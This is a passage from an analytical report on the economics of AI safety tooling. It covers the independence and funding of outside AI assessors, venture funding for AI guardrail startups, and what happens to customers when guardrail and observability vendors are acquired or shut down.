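Neither announcement sets an end date for the promises or a penalty for breaking them. Users can check the most important promise in the public code by comparing how soon the tool supports new Claude or Gemini models with how soon it supports new OpenAI models. A growing delay for Claude or Gemini would be better evidence of bias than the change of owner.

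OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to a story in The Information cited by Mowshowitz. He says Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought. He also thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but shareholders in any assessor now know that a client might pay far more for the company than for a report, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the client.

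Developers can also hire away individual assessors. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, and OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include them. A developer could similarly agree not to buy an assessment company for a few years after that company reports on it.

### Who pays the non-profits

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It does not accept money from AI companies, their employees, or anyone donating at those employees' direction.

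Hiring is currently a more pressing problem for METR than funding. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it needs people who understand how developers train their models, and most of those people could work for the developers. METR therefore has to compete with developers on pay, as its founder explained on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name elizabethbarnes.

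A non-profit can depend on a donor as much as an auditor depends on a big client. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, received $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. If an accounting firm relied this heavily on one client, people would question its independence. A donor with no stake in the company being assessed has less reason to want a favourable assessment, so relying on its donations is less worrying than relying on a developer's fees. But the donor can still influence which questions the organisation studies, and the organisation may have to close if the donor loses interest.

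The field is also small. Geoff Ralston is a donor to METR, and his fund invested in Apollo. This is not improper, but the two assessors may be less independent of each other than a reader would assume.

### Few and slow

Independent assessors can't yet examine every important system. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. GovAI considers three areas central: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. Quarterly reports on each area at five developers would add up to 60 reports a year. If each took as much work as METR's study, they would occupy about 36 people full time. METR's website lists about two dozen technical staff, who also have other work.

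This rough estimate suggests that the shortage is solvable. Even at $500,000 per person, the work would cost about $18 million a year, and METR's recent commitments would cover almost four years. Finding qualified people and persuading companies to admit them look harder than finding the money.

Slowness is harder to fix. METR began its study on 12 August and published it on 5 November. Sangfor's automated system hardens a guardrail against a new threat in less than a day, so a quarterly report on such a product would describe a version that had since changed many times. Brundage and colleagues accept that findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to state the model version and settings it covers and to lapse when these change. Assessors would periodically review what changes slowly, such as management, and monitor the rest automatically.

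### Why a company would ask for assurance

Ordinary companies that use AI have even less outside scrutiny than frontier developers. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assurance procedure for these companies. In their terms, an audit looks for failures in a finished system, while assurance also examines how people built the system, can start before release, and aims to improve it.

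An assessor first works out who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to build the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews those people, examines data and test results, scores the system against a table of good practices, and writes a report with recommendations. The researchers tried this on a tool that labels business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing. They also interviewed six experts.

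The researchers found early evidence that the procedure was usable in both settings and that it uncovered specific problems. Two trials and six interviews can't show whether assessed systems go on to do less harm, and the researchers ask for larger and longer studies. They use "third party" to mean anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system, which could include a colleague from another department. Brundage and colleagues wouldn't count that colleague as independent.

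The bigger difficulty is demand. The researchers ran both trials themselves, so the trials are not evidence that companies would buy the service. A company that commissions assurance voluntarily has to pay for it and give up staff time for interviews. A good report mostly confirms what the company already tells its customers, while a bad one creates a written record of problems that the company has to fix or explain. Companies that have serious problems to hide therefore have the least reason to commission a report.

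Brundage and colleagues are more optimistic about frontier developers. They expect a good audit to help win corporate and government customers, make insurance easier to get, and provide evidence in court that a company took reasonable care. Customers might begin to expect audits, as many already expect security certificates. But these benefits depend on whether customers, insurers and judges can tell a rigorous audit from an easy one.

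### What law and public money could change

A legal duty to undergo audits would solve the problem of demand, because it would apply to careless companies too. It could also give assessors a right of access. METR would then have less reason to protect its relationships with companies, since they couldn't shut it out after a harsh report. Companies could still keep secrets out of the published report while a regulator read the full version.

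Europe has gone furthest towards independent assessment. The EU's AI Office gained binding enforcement powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026, according to Founders Pledge, a group that advises donors. In the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they can still decide whom to admit and on what terms.

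Requiring companies to buy audits doesn't by itself make the audits independent. After the accounting scandal at Enron, the United States created a board that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so a conflict of interest remains even though the board polices it.

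Public money could prevent developers from rewarding favorable reports with more contracts. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, which a public body could use to assign an assessor to each of them. But the government would have its own interests, particularly if it used the models itself or wanted its national companies to win, and a later government could cut the budget. Assessors with several sources of income would be harder to silence than ones that relied only on the state.

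A legal duty to obtain certificates could do harm if it came before good standards. Frontier AI auditing does not yet have generally accepted, detailed criteria. Until it does, compulsory certificates would encourage shopping for easy tests, just as voluntary ones would.

Independent testing could be much simpler for the online shop's guardrail. A tester needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, but it can buy a guardrail as an ordinary customer. A public body, an insurer or a group of buyers could pay for the subscriptions, run the same attacks on every product and publish all the results. The vendors wouldn't choose the tester, pay it or edit its report, although some might try to ban published tests in their contracts.

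## Whether the money lasts long enough

A guardrail that passes an independent test will still go out of date if its vendor can't pay people to update it. Advocates of startups assume investors will cover this cost until customers do. For a young vendor, that mostly depends on raising a Series A after its seed round.

### From seed to Series A

DataTribe, an investment firm, tracks this step every quarter using PitchBook's records of American funding rounds. It also invests in young security companies, typically paying $2 million to $3 million for about a quarter of the shares, according to Fortune (2025). It therefore benefits when founders think money is scarce and accept a lower price.

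In the third quarter of 2026, more than one in three cybersecurity seed deals went to AI security companies, mostly ones that secure AI agents (Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*). Zorz also reports that cybersecurity seed deals overall fell slightly for the second quarter in a row, while seed deals across all sectors reached their highest level in about three years.

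The number of AI security startups getting seed money probably rose even if the total number of seed deals fell slightly. They made up close to 25% of the deals in the second quarter, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026). If the total fell from 100 deals to 97, AI security deals rose from about 25 to more than 32, or about a third of the total.

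The number of Series A rounds hasn't kept pace. In cybersecurity, it had stayed within the same range for three years as of the second quarter, and across all sectors it has been roughly flat since early 2025. Startups also need more revenue to raise one. An informal rule once put the requirement at about $1 million in annual recurring revenue, but DataTribe now puts it closer to $3 million for a strong Series A. If each customer pays $100,000 a year, that means 30 customers instead of 10.

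Across all sectors, the median company at Series A was worth nearly 4.6 times the median company at seed, before counting the new money. The ratio was below 3 at the end of 2024. It is a less useful warning than the revenue figure because it also rises when seed valuations fall, as they did this year. *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, puts the median seed valuation at $23 million in the second quarter, down from $35 million in the first, and the median Series A valuation at $80 million. The resulting ratio is about 3.5, but would have been 2.3 if seed valuations had held steady. In cybersecurity, the ratio was already between 3 and 4 in both 2011 and 2021, judging by VentureBeat's *Seed stage cybersecurity companies experiencing a slow of investment* (2021).

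Much of the money goes to a few companies that are already past this stage. In September HiddenLayer raised $100 million in a Series B round, partly to secure AI coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Pinpoint Search Group, a recruitment firm that tracks the industry, counted 62 seed and Series A rounds in cybersecurity that quarter, which raised $1.16 billion in total. HiddenLayer alone raised as much as five average rounds in that group. Total funding rose by about 50% from the previous quarter, although the number of deals fell at every stage. Jonathan Care told Zorz that early funding is still available to founders who can point to a buyer with a budget and to a measurable result.

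### More companies than rounds

In the second quarter of 2022, DataTribe counted 33 seed deals and 12 Series A deals in cybersecurity, according to CRN's *‘Frothy’ Early-Stage Cybersecurity Startup Funding Cools In Q2* (2022). If both numbers held every quarter, 21 of every 33 companies would never raise a Series A. If seed deals rose to 40 and Series A deals stayed at 12, 28 of every 40 would never raise one.

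Some of those companies wouldn't need the money, because their customers would already cover their costs. Others would ask their existing investors for a bridge round, a smaller sum meant to last until the next full round. An interviewee in Carta's *The VC funding market is showing signs of improvement* explained that when that source and any loans run out, the company has to find a buyer or shut down. A founder can also merge with a competitor or switch to a product that sells better.

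Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Mid-Year Market Review* (2026) counts 383 funding rounds in the first half of 2026, 24% below the three-year average, and 219 company sales, 31% above it. Either a shortage of later funding or an unusual number of eager buyers would produce this pattern.

### A founder's deadline

A hypothetical guardrail startup with $400,000 in annual recurring revenue closes a $4 million seed round. It spends a constant $250,000 a month, and its customers pay monthly. Raising a Series A and selling the company each take six months.

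| Months after the seed round | Revenue per year, if it doubles annually | Cash left | Revenue per year, if it triples annually | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.40m | $4.00m | $0.40m | $4.00m |
| 12 | $0.80m | $1.56m | $1.20m | $1.70m |
| 16 | $1.01m | $0.85m | $1.73m | $1.16m |
| 22 | $1.43m | None | $3.00m | $0.76m |

If revenue doubles every year, the money runs out in month 22. The founder has to start raising money or looking for a buyer by month 16, when her revenue reaches $1 million. That would have been enough for a Series A under the old rule, but the new rule requires $3 million, which she won't reach until month 35.

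A founder whose revenue triples every year reaches $3 million in month 22 with cash left. A month later her customers cover her costs, and she no longer needs a Series A to survive. Both companies would have qualified for one a few years ago, but the higher requirement now separates them by how fast they sell, which may have little to do with how many attacks their guardrails stop.

The slower founder has alternatives. If her costs stayed flat, a bridge round of about $1.1 million would carry her to month 35, when she would break even. She could also cut her spending by 30% in month 16. If sales kept growing at the same rate, her cash would never fall below about $160,000. If she waited until month 19 to make the same cut, she would run out of money a few months before breaking even. But if she saves money by dismissing the people who study new attacks, the company may survive while its guardrail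 gradually stops working.

Many real startups have no revenue when they raise seed money, and most increase their spending as they grow, so their money would often run out sooner than in this example. If the example's timetable is roughly right, startups that raised seed money in the third quarter of 2026 will have to decide around the end of 2027 and will run out of cash in mid-2028. If sales and closures of AI security startups haven't risen by the end of 2028, the shortage of Series A rounds will have mattered less than we would now expect from the figures.

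The online shop should compare these dates with the end date of its contract. If it signs for three years when the slower startup is in month 12, the contract will outlast the startup's current cash by 26 months.

### What customers spend

A startup can fund a guardrail with investors' money only until that money runs out, but it can keep earning revenue for as long as customers find the product worth buying. A record year for funding is therefore weak evidence that customers want what the startups sell.

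Gartner forecasts $2.8 billion in spending on securing AI in 2026, which is small compared with the $220 billion cybersecurity market described in McKinsey's *Securing the agentic enterprise*. In principle, it is still enough to support many vendors. If each of the 239 products in Zeltser and Yu's catalogue earned $3 million a year, together they would take about a quarter of it. But platform vendors and cloud providers compete for the same money, and the total doesn't show how much is left for startups.

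Surveys suggest that companies need protection, but that doesn't mean they will pay for it. Notable Capital, an investor in security startups, and the bank Morgan Stanley surveyed security chiefs at more than 100 large companies this year. According to Upstarts Media's *These Startups Can Capitalize On AI Security's Coming Boom (And Doom)*, 71% of their organisations already used AI agents in production, and more than half described their security for such tools as early-stage or immature. A security chief who gives that answer might buy a startup's guardrail, wait for her platform vendor to add one, or have her own engineers build one.

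SecurityWeek reports that Pinpoint's review of 2025 found companies under budget pressure choosing fewer suppliers and larger contracts. That favours platform vendors. But McKinsey expects departments outside security to pay for more protection themselves, so a survey of security budgets could miss a guardrail that the online shop's engineers bought for their support agent.

The renewal rate would be the most useful figure. If 90% of customers renewed without a large discount, a vendor's investors would have good reason to keep paying for growth. A high renewal rate would not prove that the guardrail works, since customers may renew only because switching vendors is a nuisance.

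### What the totals include

Data providers disagree even about how much money went into cybersecurity as a whole. Crowdfund Insider's *Cybersecurity Venture Capital Activity Declined Sharply in Q3 2025* (2025) and Zabelin and Allaway's *Cybersecurity VC Trends* (2026) report PitchBook's figures for two recent quarters. Pinpoint Search Group's *Cybersecurity Funding Surges 37% in Q2 2025, Signaling Strongest Year Since 2022* (2025) and Security Point Break's *Cybersecurity Funding Doubles to $4.6 Billion in First Quarter* (2026) give Pinpoint's figures. The investment banks Houlihan Lokey and Momentum Cyber published their own counts in *Cybersecurity Quarterly Update* (2025) and *Cybersecurity Quarterly Market Review* (2026), respectively. CryptoRank (2026) and Startup Kit Arabic's *So Far, 2026 Is A Solid Year For Cybersecurity Startup Funding* (2026) reproduce data from Crunchbase, which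 tracks startups in every industry.

| Who counted | Money, Q3 2025 | Rounds, Q3 2025 | Money, Q1 2026 | Rounds, Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook | $2.6bn | 158 | About $5bn | – |
| Pinpoint | $2.95bn | 95 | $4.62bn | – |
| Houlihan Lokey | $3.3bn | 242 | – | – |
| Momentum Cyber | – | – | $3.8bn | 211 |
| Crunchbase | – | – | About $6.2bn | Just under 200 |

Crunchbase's total is higher partly because it includes privacy companies, one of which raised $375 million. The providers also disagree about growth. For the first quarter of 2026, Pinpoint found that funding had doubled in a year, while Momentum Cyber found a rise of 33%.

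Counts also change after publication. Momentum Cyber's count of 2025 rounds rose from 734 in January, when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported it, to 820 by April. DataTribe's seed counts may change even more. In October 2021 it counted 25 cybersecurity seed deals in the second quarter of that year, but the percentage fall it reported a year later implies 41. It may have changed its method in between. Either way, the slight fall in seed deals this autumn could disappear once late reports come in.

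The label "AI security" is a bigger problem for measuring this market. Totals often combine companies that protect AI systems, such as Zenity and WitnessAI, with companies that use AI for ordinary security work, such as 7AI and Dropzone AI (examples from Fortune, 2025). Momentum Cyber's review highlights six large AI security rounds from the first quarter of 2026. Five of them, worth $742 million together, went to companies that mainly use AI for ordinary security. Tenex, for example, runs customers' security operations with AI agents, and XBOW uses AI to find weaknesses in software. The sixth went to a data security company, and none went to a guardrail specialist.

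The categories aren't consistent either. Momentum Cyber lists Tenex under AI security, but lists a $140 million round for another company with AI-run security operations under "security operations". It classes Upwind as cloud security, while *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In October 2026* (Whiting, 2026) calls Upwind an AI security heavyweight. PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) uses a very broad category, "AI-native cybersecurity", which made up 50.5% of global cybersecurity venture deals in 2025.

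DataTribe counts companies that use AI to run security operations separately from AI security companies, so its figure of one in three seed deals is a better guide to the supply of new AI safety tools than the broader totals.

### Funding as a sign of health

Optimists can argue that investors' willingness to pay may reflect demand that outsiders can't see, because investors have seen the startups' accounts and spoken to their customers. PitchBook found that AI cybersecurity companies raise larger rounds sooner than their competitors and have given investors better returns. If AI companies also win a growing share of the Series A rounds, the flat total will mostly hurt startups that sell something else. This is hard to confirm for guardrails because PitchBook's category is so broad.

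A startup that is bought may also have succeeded. Otto reports that established companies often have to change both their technology and their culture to add AI to old products, so buying a startup can be easier. Momentum Cyber's list of 15 fast-growing companies acquired in early 2026 includes seven in AI security. Five of those had only 13 to 33 employees, but all seven had added staff over the previous 18 months. The list covers only fast growers, so it can't show how many sellers were desperate, but it does show that some startups sell while they are small and doing well.

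Momentum Cyber's *The Capital Markets of AI in Cybersecurity* (2026) values AI-native platforms at 15 to 20 times yearly revenue or more. At 15 times, the slower founder in the example could sell for $15 million in month 16, almost four times what her investors put in. She would probably get less, because those valuations describe larger companies and a buyer who learns she has six months of cash left can wait for a lower price.

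The prospect of selling a startup for a good price encourages people to try difficult ideas, but the shop still needs someone to keep updating the guardrail after the investors have been paid.

The optimistic case also depends on investors staying interested. In the first quarter of 2023, DataTribe counted only 21 seed, Series A and Series B deals in cybersecurity, the fewest since early 2015, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report finds even cybersecurity VC funding fell off a cliff* (2023). Less than a year earlier, it had counted 45 seed and Series A deals in one quarter. A similar fall in 2027 would hit AI security startups just as many of them needed their next round. Startups whose revenue already covered their costs could keep updating their tools, so the shop should ask a vendor about its revenue and spending before giving weight to the size of its last round.

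## What happens when a vendor is bought or closes

When a vendor is bought or closes, the online shop can lose its tool within weeks, be left with a tool that nobody updates, or keep the same tool with more engineers working on it. All three have happened since late 2024, to guardrails and observability tools and to more general software for building AI applications.

### When the buyer wants the staff

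Humanloop, a startup that began at University College London, sold software for managing prompts, testing AI applications and recording what they did. In mid-July 2025 it emailed its customers that it was being acquired and would shut its platform on 8 September. It offered tools for exporting data and warned that it would delete everything from its servers and backups soon after the closure. One recipient, BillinghamJ, posted the email on the forum Hacker News in *Tell HN*.

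On 13 August Humanloop (2025) announced that it was joining Anthropic. It had stopped billing on 30 July and promised to contact customers about partial refunds if their yearly subscriptions ran past the closing date. Customers therefore lost little money, but they had only about seven and a half weeks to find and move to a new tool.

If the online shop's agent had fetched its prompts from Humanloop each time it ran, it would have stopped working on 8 September unless an engineer had changed the code. The shop could also have lost its records. If a customer had complained in October about an order the agent cancelled in June, staff could have investigated only if somebody had exported the June logs.

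Anthropic hired Humanloop's three founders and several of its engineers and researchers but did not acquire its technology, according to *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025). This left the people best able to maintain Humanloop's product working for a company that didn't own it.

Within about two days of the Hacker News post, people from four competing companies had replied, offering to help customers move. This supports the case for a market with many sellers, since a customer who loses one supplier can quickly find another, though the new supplier may be just as likely to close.

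Apple made a similar deal with WhyLabs, which monitored AI applications and blocked harmful inputs and outputs. GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under-the-radar acquisition* cites a European Commission notice that Apple obtained a non-exclusive licence to the technology and the right to hire some of the staff. WhyLabs stopped operating, but because the licence was non-exclusive, it could still offer its code to others, and it released its whole platform as open source.

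A former user interviewed in PeerSpot's *What is your primary use case for WhyLabs* had used the service to track requests across several agents and their tools. He noted that anyone can now set up the software themselves. That is a much better outcome than Humanloop's, but customers who used to pay for a hosted service now need a server and someone to maintain it.

Running a vendor's software on your own servers doesn't always protect you, as Neptune's customers discovered. Neptune made a tool for tracking the training of AI models. It wasn't a safety product, but many companies bought it the way they buy safety tools. On 3 December 2025, Neptune (2025) announced that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company. Neptune switched off its hosted service on 5 March 2026 and began deleting the remaining data the same day.

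Three days later it also planned to delete the packaged software that other customers used to install Neptune on their own machines. Anyone who hadn't saved a copy would no longer be able to download one. Neptune negotiated licences and support with each of these customers separately. Unlike users of open-source software, Neptune's customers needed the owner's permission to continue.

Neptune otherwise handled the closure carefully. It gave three months' notice, refunded unused service and promised not to pass customers' data to OpenAI. It also published instructions for moving to at least six other products, though customers still had to do the work of moving.

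### The slow end of LLM Guard

LLM Guard, a free guardrail, changed owners twice before the last one archived it. A small company, Laiyer AI, created it. Protect AI bought Laiyer in January 2024 and promised a commercial version with more features (Protect AI, 2024). Protect AI counted 13,000 downloads of the software and 2.5 million of its detection models in the previous 30 days, although automated systems often download the same file many times.

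Protect AI's last release of LLM Guard came out in May 2025, a month after Palo Alto Networks announced that it would buy the company. Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed the purchase on 22 July and said it would build Protect AI's technology into Prisma AIRS, its own AI security suite, but did not mention LLM Guard.

Ben reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that the LLM Guard repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. He works for Grepture, which sells a competing product and hopes to win LLM Guard's users. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* supports this account but gives no date, and reports that Protect AI no longer maintains the project or its detection models.

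The tool had gone 14 months without a release when it was archived, so checking the date of the last release would have warned users much sooner than the formal announcement did. That release came before the sale was complete, so the sale may not fully explain why releases stopped. Still, Palo Alto Networks had little commercial reason to maintain a free tool that did part of what Prisma AIRS does.

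Someone had started a maintained copy before the original closed. The open-source licence allows such copies, which is one of the best reasons to choose an open-source guardrail. *LLM Guard Rails*, the copy's page in the public Python software library PyPI, lists two security fixes, several bug fixes, support for newer Python versions and a new scanner with more than ten built-in attack patterns.

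The copy doesn't list any retrained detection models. Volunteers can fix a bug fairly easily, but retraining a detector takes recent examples of attacks, computing power and people who know how to test the result. The copy also seems to be hosted on one developer's account, so the shop would depend on somebody it knows even less about than Palo Alto Networks.

### What goes out of date

LLM Guard contains 15 scanners for inputs and 20 for outputs. Without upkeep, some of them will get worse much sooner than others.

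Attack detectors are the most at risk when updates stop. LLM Guard uses a trained model to recognise prompt injection, and attackers keep inventing prompts that were not in its training data. Piet and colleagues tested a different detector, which got much worse after nine months without updates. LLM Guard's last release is about 19 months old.

Scanners that look for fixed patterns can become outdated too. One of LLM Guard's scanners looks for passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to other services. Ben points out that when a provider introduces a new key format, an old scanner won't detect keys in that format. The shop's agent could then paste a working key into a reply without the guardrail detecting it.

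A guardrail also depends on other people's software. LLM Guard runs only on Python versions 3.10 to 3.12, so if the shop's engineers want to move their agent to version 3.13, they can't install the guardrail alongside it. They could keep the agent on an older version, or run the guardrail separately as a small server, which LLM Guard supports. Running it separately solves the conflict, but the guardrail still needs an older version of Python.

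That old software may contain security holes. The maintained copy fixed two, one by updating the library that masks personal data and a critical one in the library that runs the detection models. Such holes matter more in a guardrail than in most programs because a guardrail reads every message, including any names and addresses that customers type.

Other scanners, such as the one that checks whether a reply is in a valid data format and the one that limits prompt length, will work for years. A company that can't replace everything at once should start by replacing the prompt injection detector and fixing the security holes.

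The shop also has to notice the problem. When Humanloop's service stopped, any program that relied on it would have failed immediately. An archived guardrail still installs and still approves or blocks each message, so nothing looks wrong when it starts missing attacks. The shop has more time to act than Humanloop's customers did, but it may not realise it needs to.

### Products that became part of a suite

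Coralogix, an observability company, bought Aporia in December 2024. Aporia sold observability tools and guardrails to companies including DoorDash, Bosch and Munich Re. Calcalist's *Coralogix acquires Aporia in $50M deal to boost AI system transparency* puts the price at an estimated $50 million in cash and shares.

When Coralogix bought Aporia, it took on the whole team and put Aporia's founders in charge of a new AI research centre (Coralogix, 2024). It expected to spend tens of millions of dollars on the centre and double its staff within two years. Three months after the purchase, Coralogix released AI Center, which monitors the quality and security of AI applications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coralogix expands AI observability with AI Center for quality and security monitoring* (2025).

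According to Coralogix's *Guardrails*, a developer now adds Coralogix's software library to the application and calls it before a prompt reaches the model or before a reply reaches the user. If a message breaks a rule, the library raises an error and the application's code determines what happens next. A company that already uses Coralogix would find this convenient, but one that chose Aporia as a specialist is now a customer of a much broader platform.

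The staff stayed, the buyer promised more money and customers got a new product quickly, all of which supporters of platforms predict. None of this shows that the guardrail catches more attacks than it did in 2024. That would require testing both versions.

Portkey seems to be following the same path. It makes a gateway that gives a company access to many models, with guardrails and logging built in. Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of Portkey on 29 May 2026 and is adding it to Prisma AIRS. PostHog's *The best Helicone alternatives & competitors, compared* reports that development continues but increasingly serves the security needs of large companies. A small online shop may not need the improvements.

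Six weeks after completing that purchase, Palo Alto Networks had a new gateway with guardrails and had archived LLM Guard. An owner can invest in one product and abandon another, so customers can't predict much about a particular tool's future from its owner's size and resources.

### Services that kept running

Helicone records what AI applications send to and receive from models. It had served 16,000 organisations when Mintlify, a documentation software company, bought it in March 2026. Gottdank (2026) told users in *Helicone is joining Mintlify* that the service would stay online "for the foreseeable future" in maintenance mode, with security updates, bug fixes and support for new models.

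PostHog, which sells a competing tool, says Helicone has closed to new customers and will get no new features. Mintlify has promised to help existing customers move to another platform, which suggests it doesn't expect them to stay permanently.

Even so, maintenance mode is far better than what LLM Guard's users got. It also suits an observability tool better than it would suit a guardrail, because an observability tool has to support new models and new kinds of agent but doesn't have to defend against attackers. The shop could reasonably keep using Helicone for a year while it looked for alternatives.

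Langfuse, another observability tool, has fared even better since ClickHouse, a database company, bought it in January 2026. Klingen (2026) announced the sale in *Langfuse January Update*, telling users that nothing would change for them except that Langfuse could develop faster. ClickHouse promised to keep the main features open source and to run Langfuse's cloud service as a separate product.

Founders often make such promises on the day of a sale, so what the company does later is better evidence. In May, Langfuse began letting users log in with an account from its new owner (*Sign in with ClickHouse Cloud*, 2026), and it has also launched a gateway for AI requests. PostHog, which would gain if Langfuse's customers left, agrees that Langfuse is still under active development. The new login ties the two companies' products more closely together, but it does not suggest that Langfuse is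 being neglected.

The buyer's own business goes some way towards explaining these outcomes:

| Product | Buyer | Buyer's main business | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanloop | Anthropic (staff only) | AI models | Closed |
| Neptune | OpenAI | AI models | Closed |
| WhyLabs | Apple (staff and a licence) | Phones and computers | Service closed, code released |
| Helicone | Mintlify | Documentation software | Fixes but no new features |
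| LLM Guard | Palo Alto Networks | Security products | Code available but unmaintained |
| Aporia | Coralogix | Observability | Became part of a platform |
| Portkey | Palo Alto Networks | Security products | Becoming part of a platform |
| Langfuse | ClickHouse | Databases | Still developed as a separate service |

Coralogix and Palo Alto Networks kept tools that they could sell to their existing customers. Langfuse already ran on ClickHouse's database, so every new Langfuse user could bring business to ClickHouse. Anthropic, OpenAI, Apple and Mintlify mainly had internal uses for the vendors' staff or technology.

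Eight cases are too few to prove a rule, and LLM Guard doesn't fit the pattern neatly. The cases also aren't a random sample, since closures get more attention than products that quietly continue, partly because competitors such as Grepture and PostHog write guides for the customers left behind. Promptfoo will be a useful test because its buyer, OpenAI, is an AI developer that has promised to keep the product going.

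Someone could measure how often AI safety tools survive an acquisition by listing every tool acquired in 2024 or 2025, then checking two years after each acquisition whether customers could still use it and when it was last updated. The list should come from acquisition records so that it includes products nobody has complained about.

Tools that were never for sale can disappear too. Google will close Perspective API, a filter that scores how toxic a comment is, on 31 December 2026. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Google says that it is turning to new challenges as AI develops and won't offer direct help with migration. It gave users at least ten months' notice, far more than Humanloop did. Google also had far more money to keep its service running, but an owner in no danger of bankruptcy can still lose interest in a tool.

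### Closing with money in the bank

TensorZero made free software for building applications on language models. The software was general infrastructure, not mainly a safety product, but the company's closure shows that a vendor's funding is not enough to predict whether it will last. TensorZero announced a $7.3 million seed round in August 2025. VentureBeat's *TensorZero nabs $7.3M seed* reported that the software's repository had grown from about 3,000 stars (public bookmarks) to more than 9,700 in recent months.

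TensorZero closed in June 2026. Gabriel Bianconi, its co-founder and chief executive, answered questions in a discussion started by hek2sch (2026), *AI OSS tool repo goes archived over night after raising $7.3M Seed*. The company had raised the $7.3 million in 2024 and spent only about $3 million of it, mostly on salaries for a small team. It was returning the rest to its investors.

The company had existed for about two and a half years, so it had spent an average of roughly $100,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining $4.3 million would have lasted another three and a half years, which would have reassured a customer who asked about its runway.

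Bianconi said that many factors had played a part, but he singled out the need for an open-source company to succeed twice, first with a free project that people want to use and then with a product they will pay for. He added that the AI market moves so quickly that a company can easily make a mistake and fall behind. Popularity helped TensorZero with the free project but evidently not enough with the paid product.

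Closing early can make sense for a startup's founders and investors, but not for its users. Investors get some of their money back, and one participant argued that founders who return money will find it easier to raise more for their next company than founders who spend everything on desperate changes of plan.

TensorZero's users kept the code, which its licence lets them copy and change, but lost the team that maintained it. A user in the same discussion complained that the archiving came without notice. Another pointed out that TensorZero had published a warning about a serious security flaw the week before. Nothing in the discussion connects the flaw to the closure. Users now have to find and fix any later flaws themselves.

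### Few closures so far

SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, says in *The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026) that AI companies made up 14.4% of the closures it handled in the first half of 2026, down from 17.7% two years earlier. The report contrasts this with AI's 86% share of the money invested in American startups.

That comparison makes AI companies look safer than they are. Rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 87.5% of all the money, so most of it went to relatively few companies. The comparison should use the percentage of startups that are AI companies, which could be much closer to 14%.

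The number of AI companies closing can also rise while their share of all closures falls. For example, if total closures rose from 100 to 150 while AI's share fell from 17.7% to 14.4%, AI closures would rise from about 18 to about 22. SimpleClosure says in one place that it saw the fewest AI closures in its history, and in another that the drop in share is not due to fewer AI companies closing. It doesn't give the counts needed to tell which is right.

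SimpleClosure's figures cover only its own clients and include all kinds of AI companies, not just safety vendors. They may also miss many cases in which customers lose a product or its updates. Humanloop's staff found new jobs, but its customers lost the product. LLM Guard's customers lost updates even though its owner is a thriving public company. Many products can therefore disappear even if few vendors go bankrupt. SimpleClosure cites PitchBook's count of acqui-hires in AI and machine learning, which rose from 181 in 2024 to 322 in 2025.

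Many of the companies are also too young to have failed. The median AI company that closed was 2.3 years old, and SimpleClosure expects to learn over the next two to three years how the current generation has fared. Startups that raised seed money this autumn are on a similar timetable, since they will need more by mid-2028.

TensorZero had an unusual amount of cash left when it stopped, whereas the median AI company in the report closed with $30,000 in the bank. Choosing to stop was less unusual. Among companies that gave a reason for closing, 28.1% cited a lack of money and 27.6% cited a change of priorities, burnout or conflict between founders. The shop can check a vendor's accounts for signs that it is running out of money, but they probably won't show the other problems.

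### Four vendors for three years

Even a modest risk adds up for a customer with several suppliers. Suppose the customer buys red teaming, a guardrail, an observability tool and a system for managing agents' permissions from four vendors. Suppose also that each vendor has a 15% chance of being sold or closing each year, independently of the others.

One vendor then has a 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 chance, or about 61%, of getting through three years unchanged. The chance that all four of the shop's vendors do is 0.85¹², or about 14%, with one factor of 0.85 for each vendor in each year.

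| Assumed yearly chance of sale or closure | One vendor unchanged after three years | All four unchanged after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 54% |
| 10% | 73% | 28% |
| 15% | 61% | 14% |

These rates are assumptions, and the true rate may fall outside the table. In 2026, other companies bought or agreed to buy at least 15 makers of AI security and observability tools, equal to about 6% of the 239 products in Zeltser and Yu's catalogue. The comparison is rough because the two lists don't match exactly. The yearly rate for startups alone is probably above 6%, because the catalogue includes products from large companies that nobody is likely to buy, and the count of 15 leaves out closures and sales that attracted little notice. Estimating how far above 6% would take better records.

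A sale doesn't always hurt the shop, as Langfuse's users found. If half of all sales and closures left customers without the product or its updates, a 15% yearly risk that each vendor is sold or closes would mean a 7.5% yearly risk of harm from each. The shop would then have about a 39% chance of keeping all four tools in working order for three years. Its chances would be better if the fraction were lower than half, as it may be once we count the cases that went smoothly and drew little attention.

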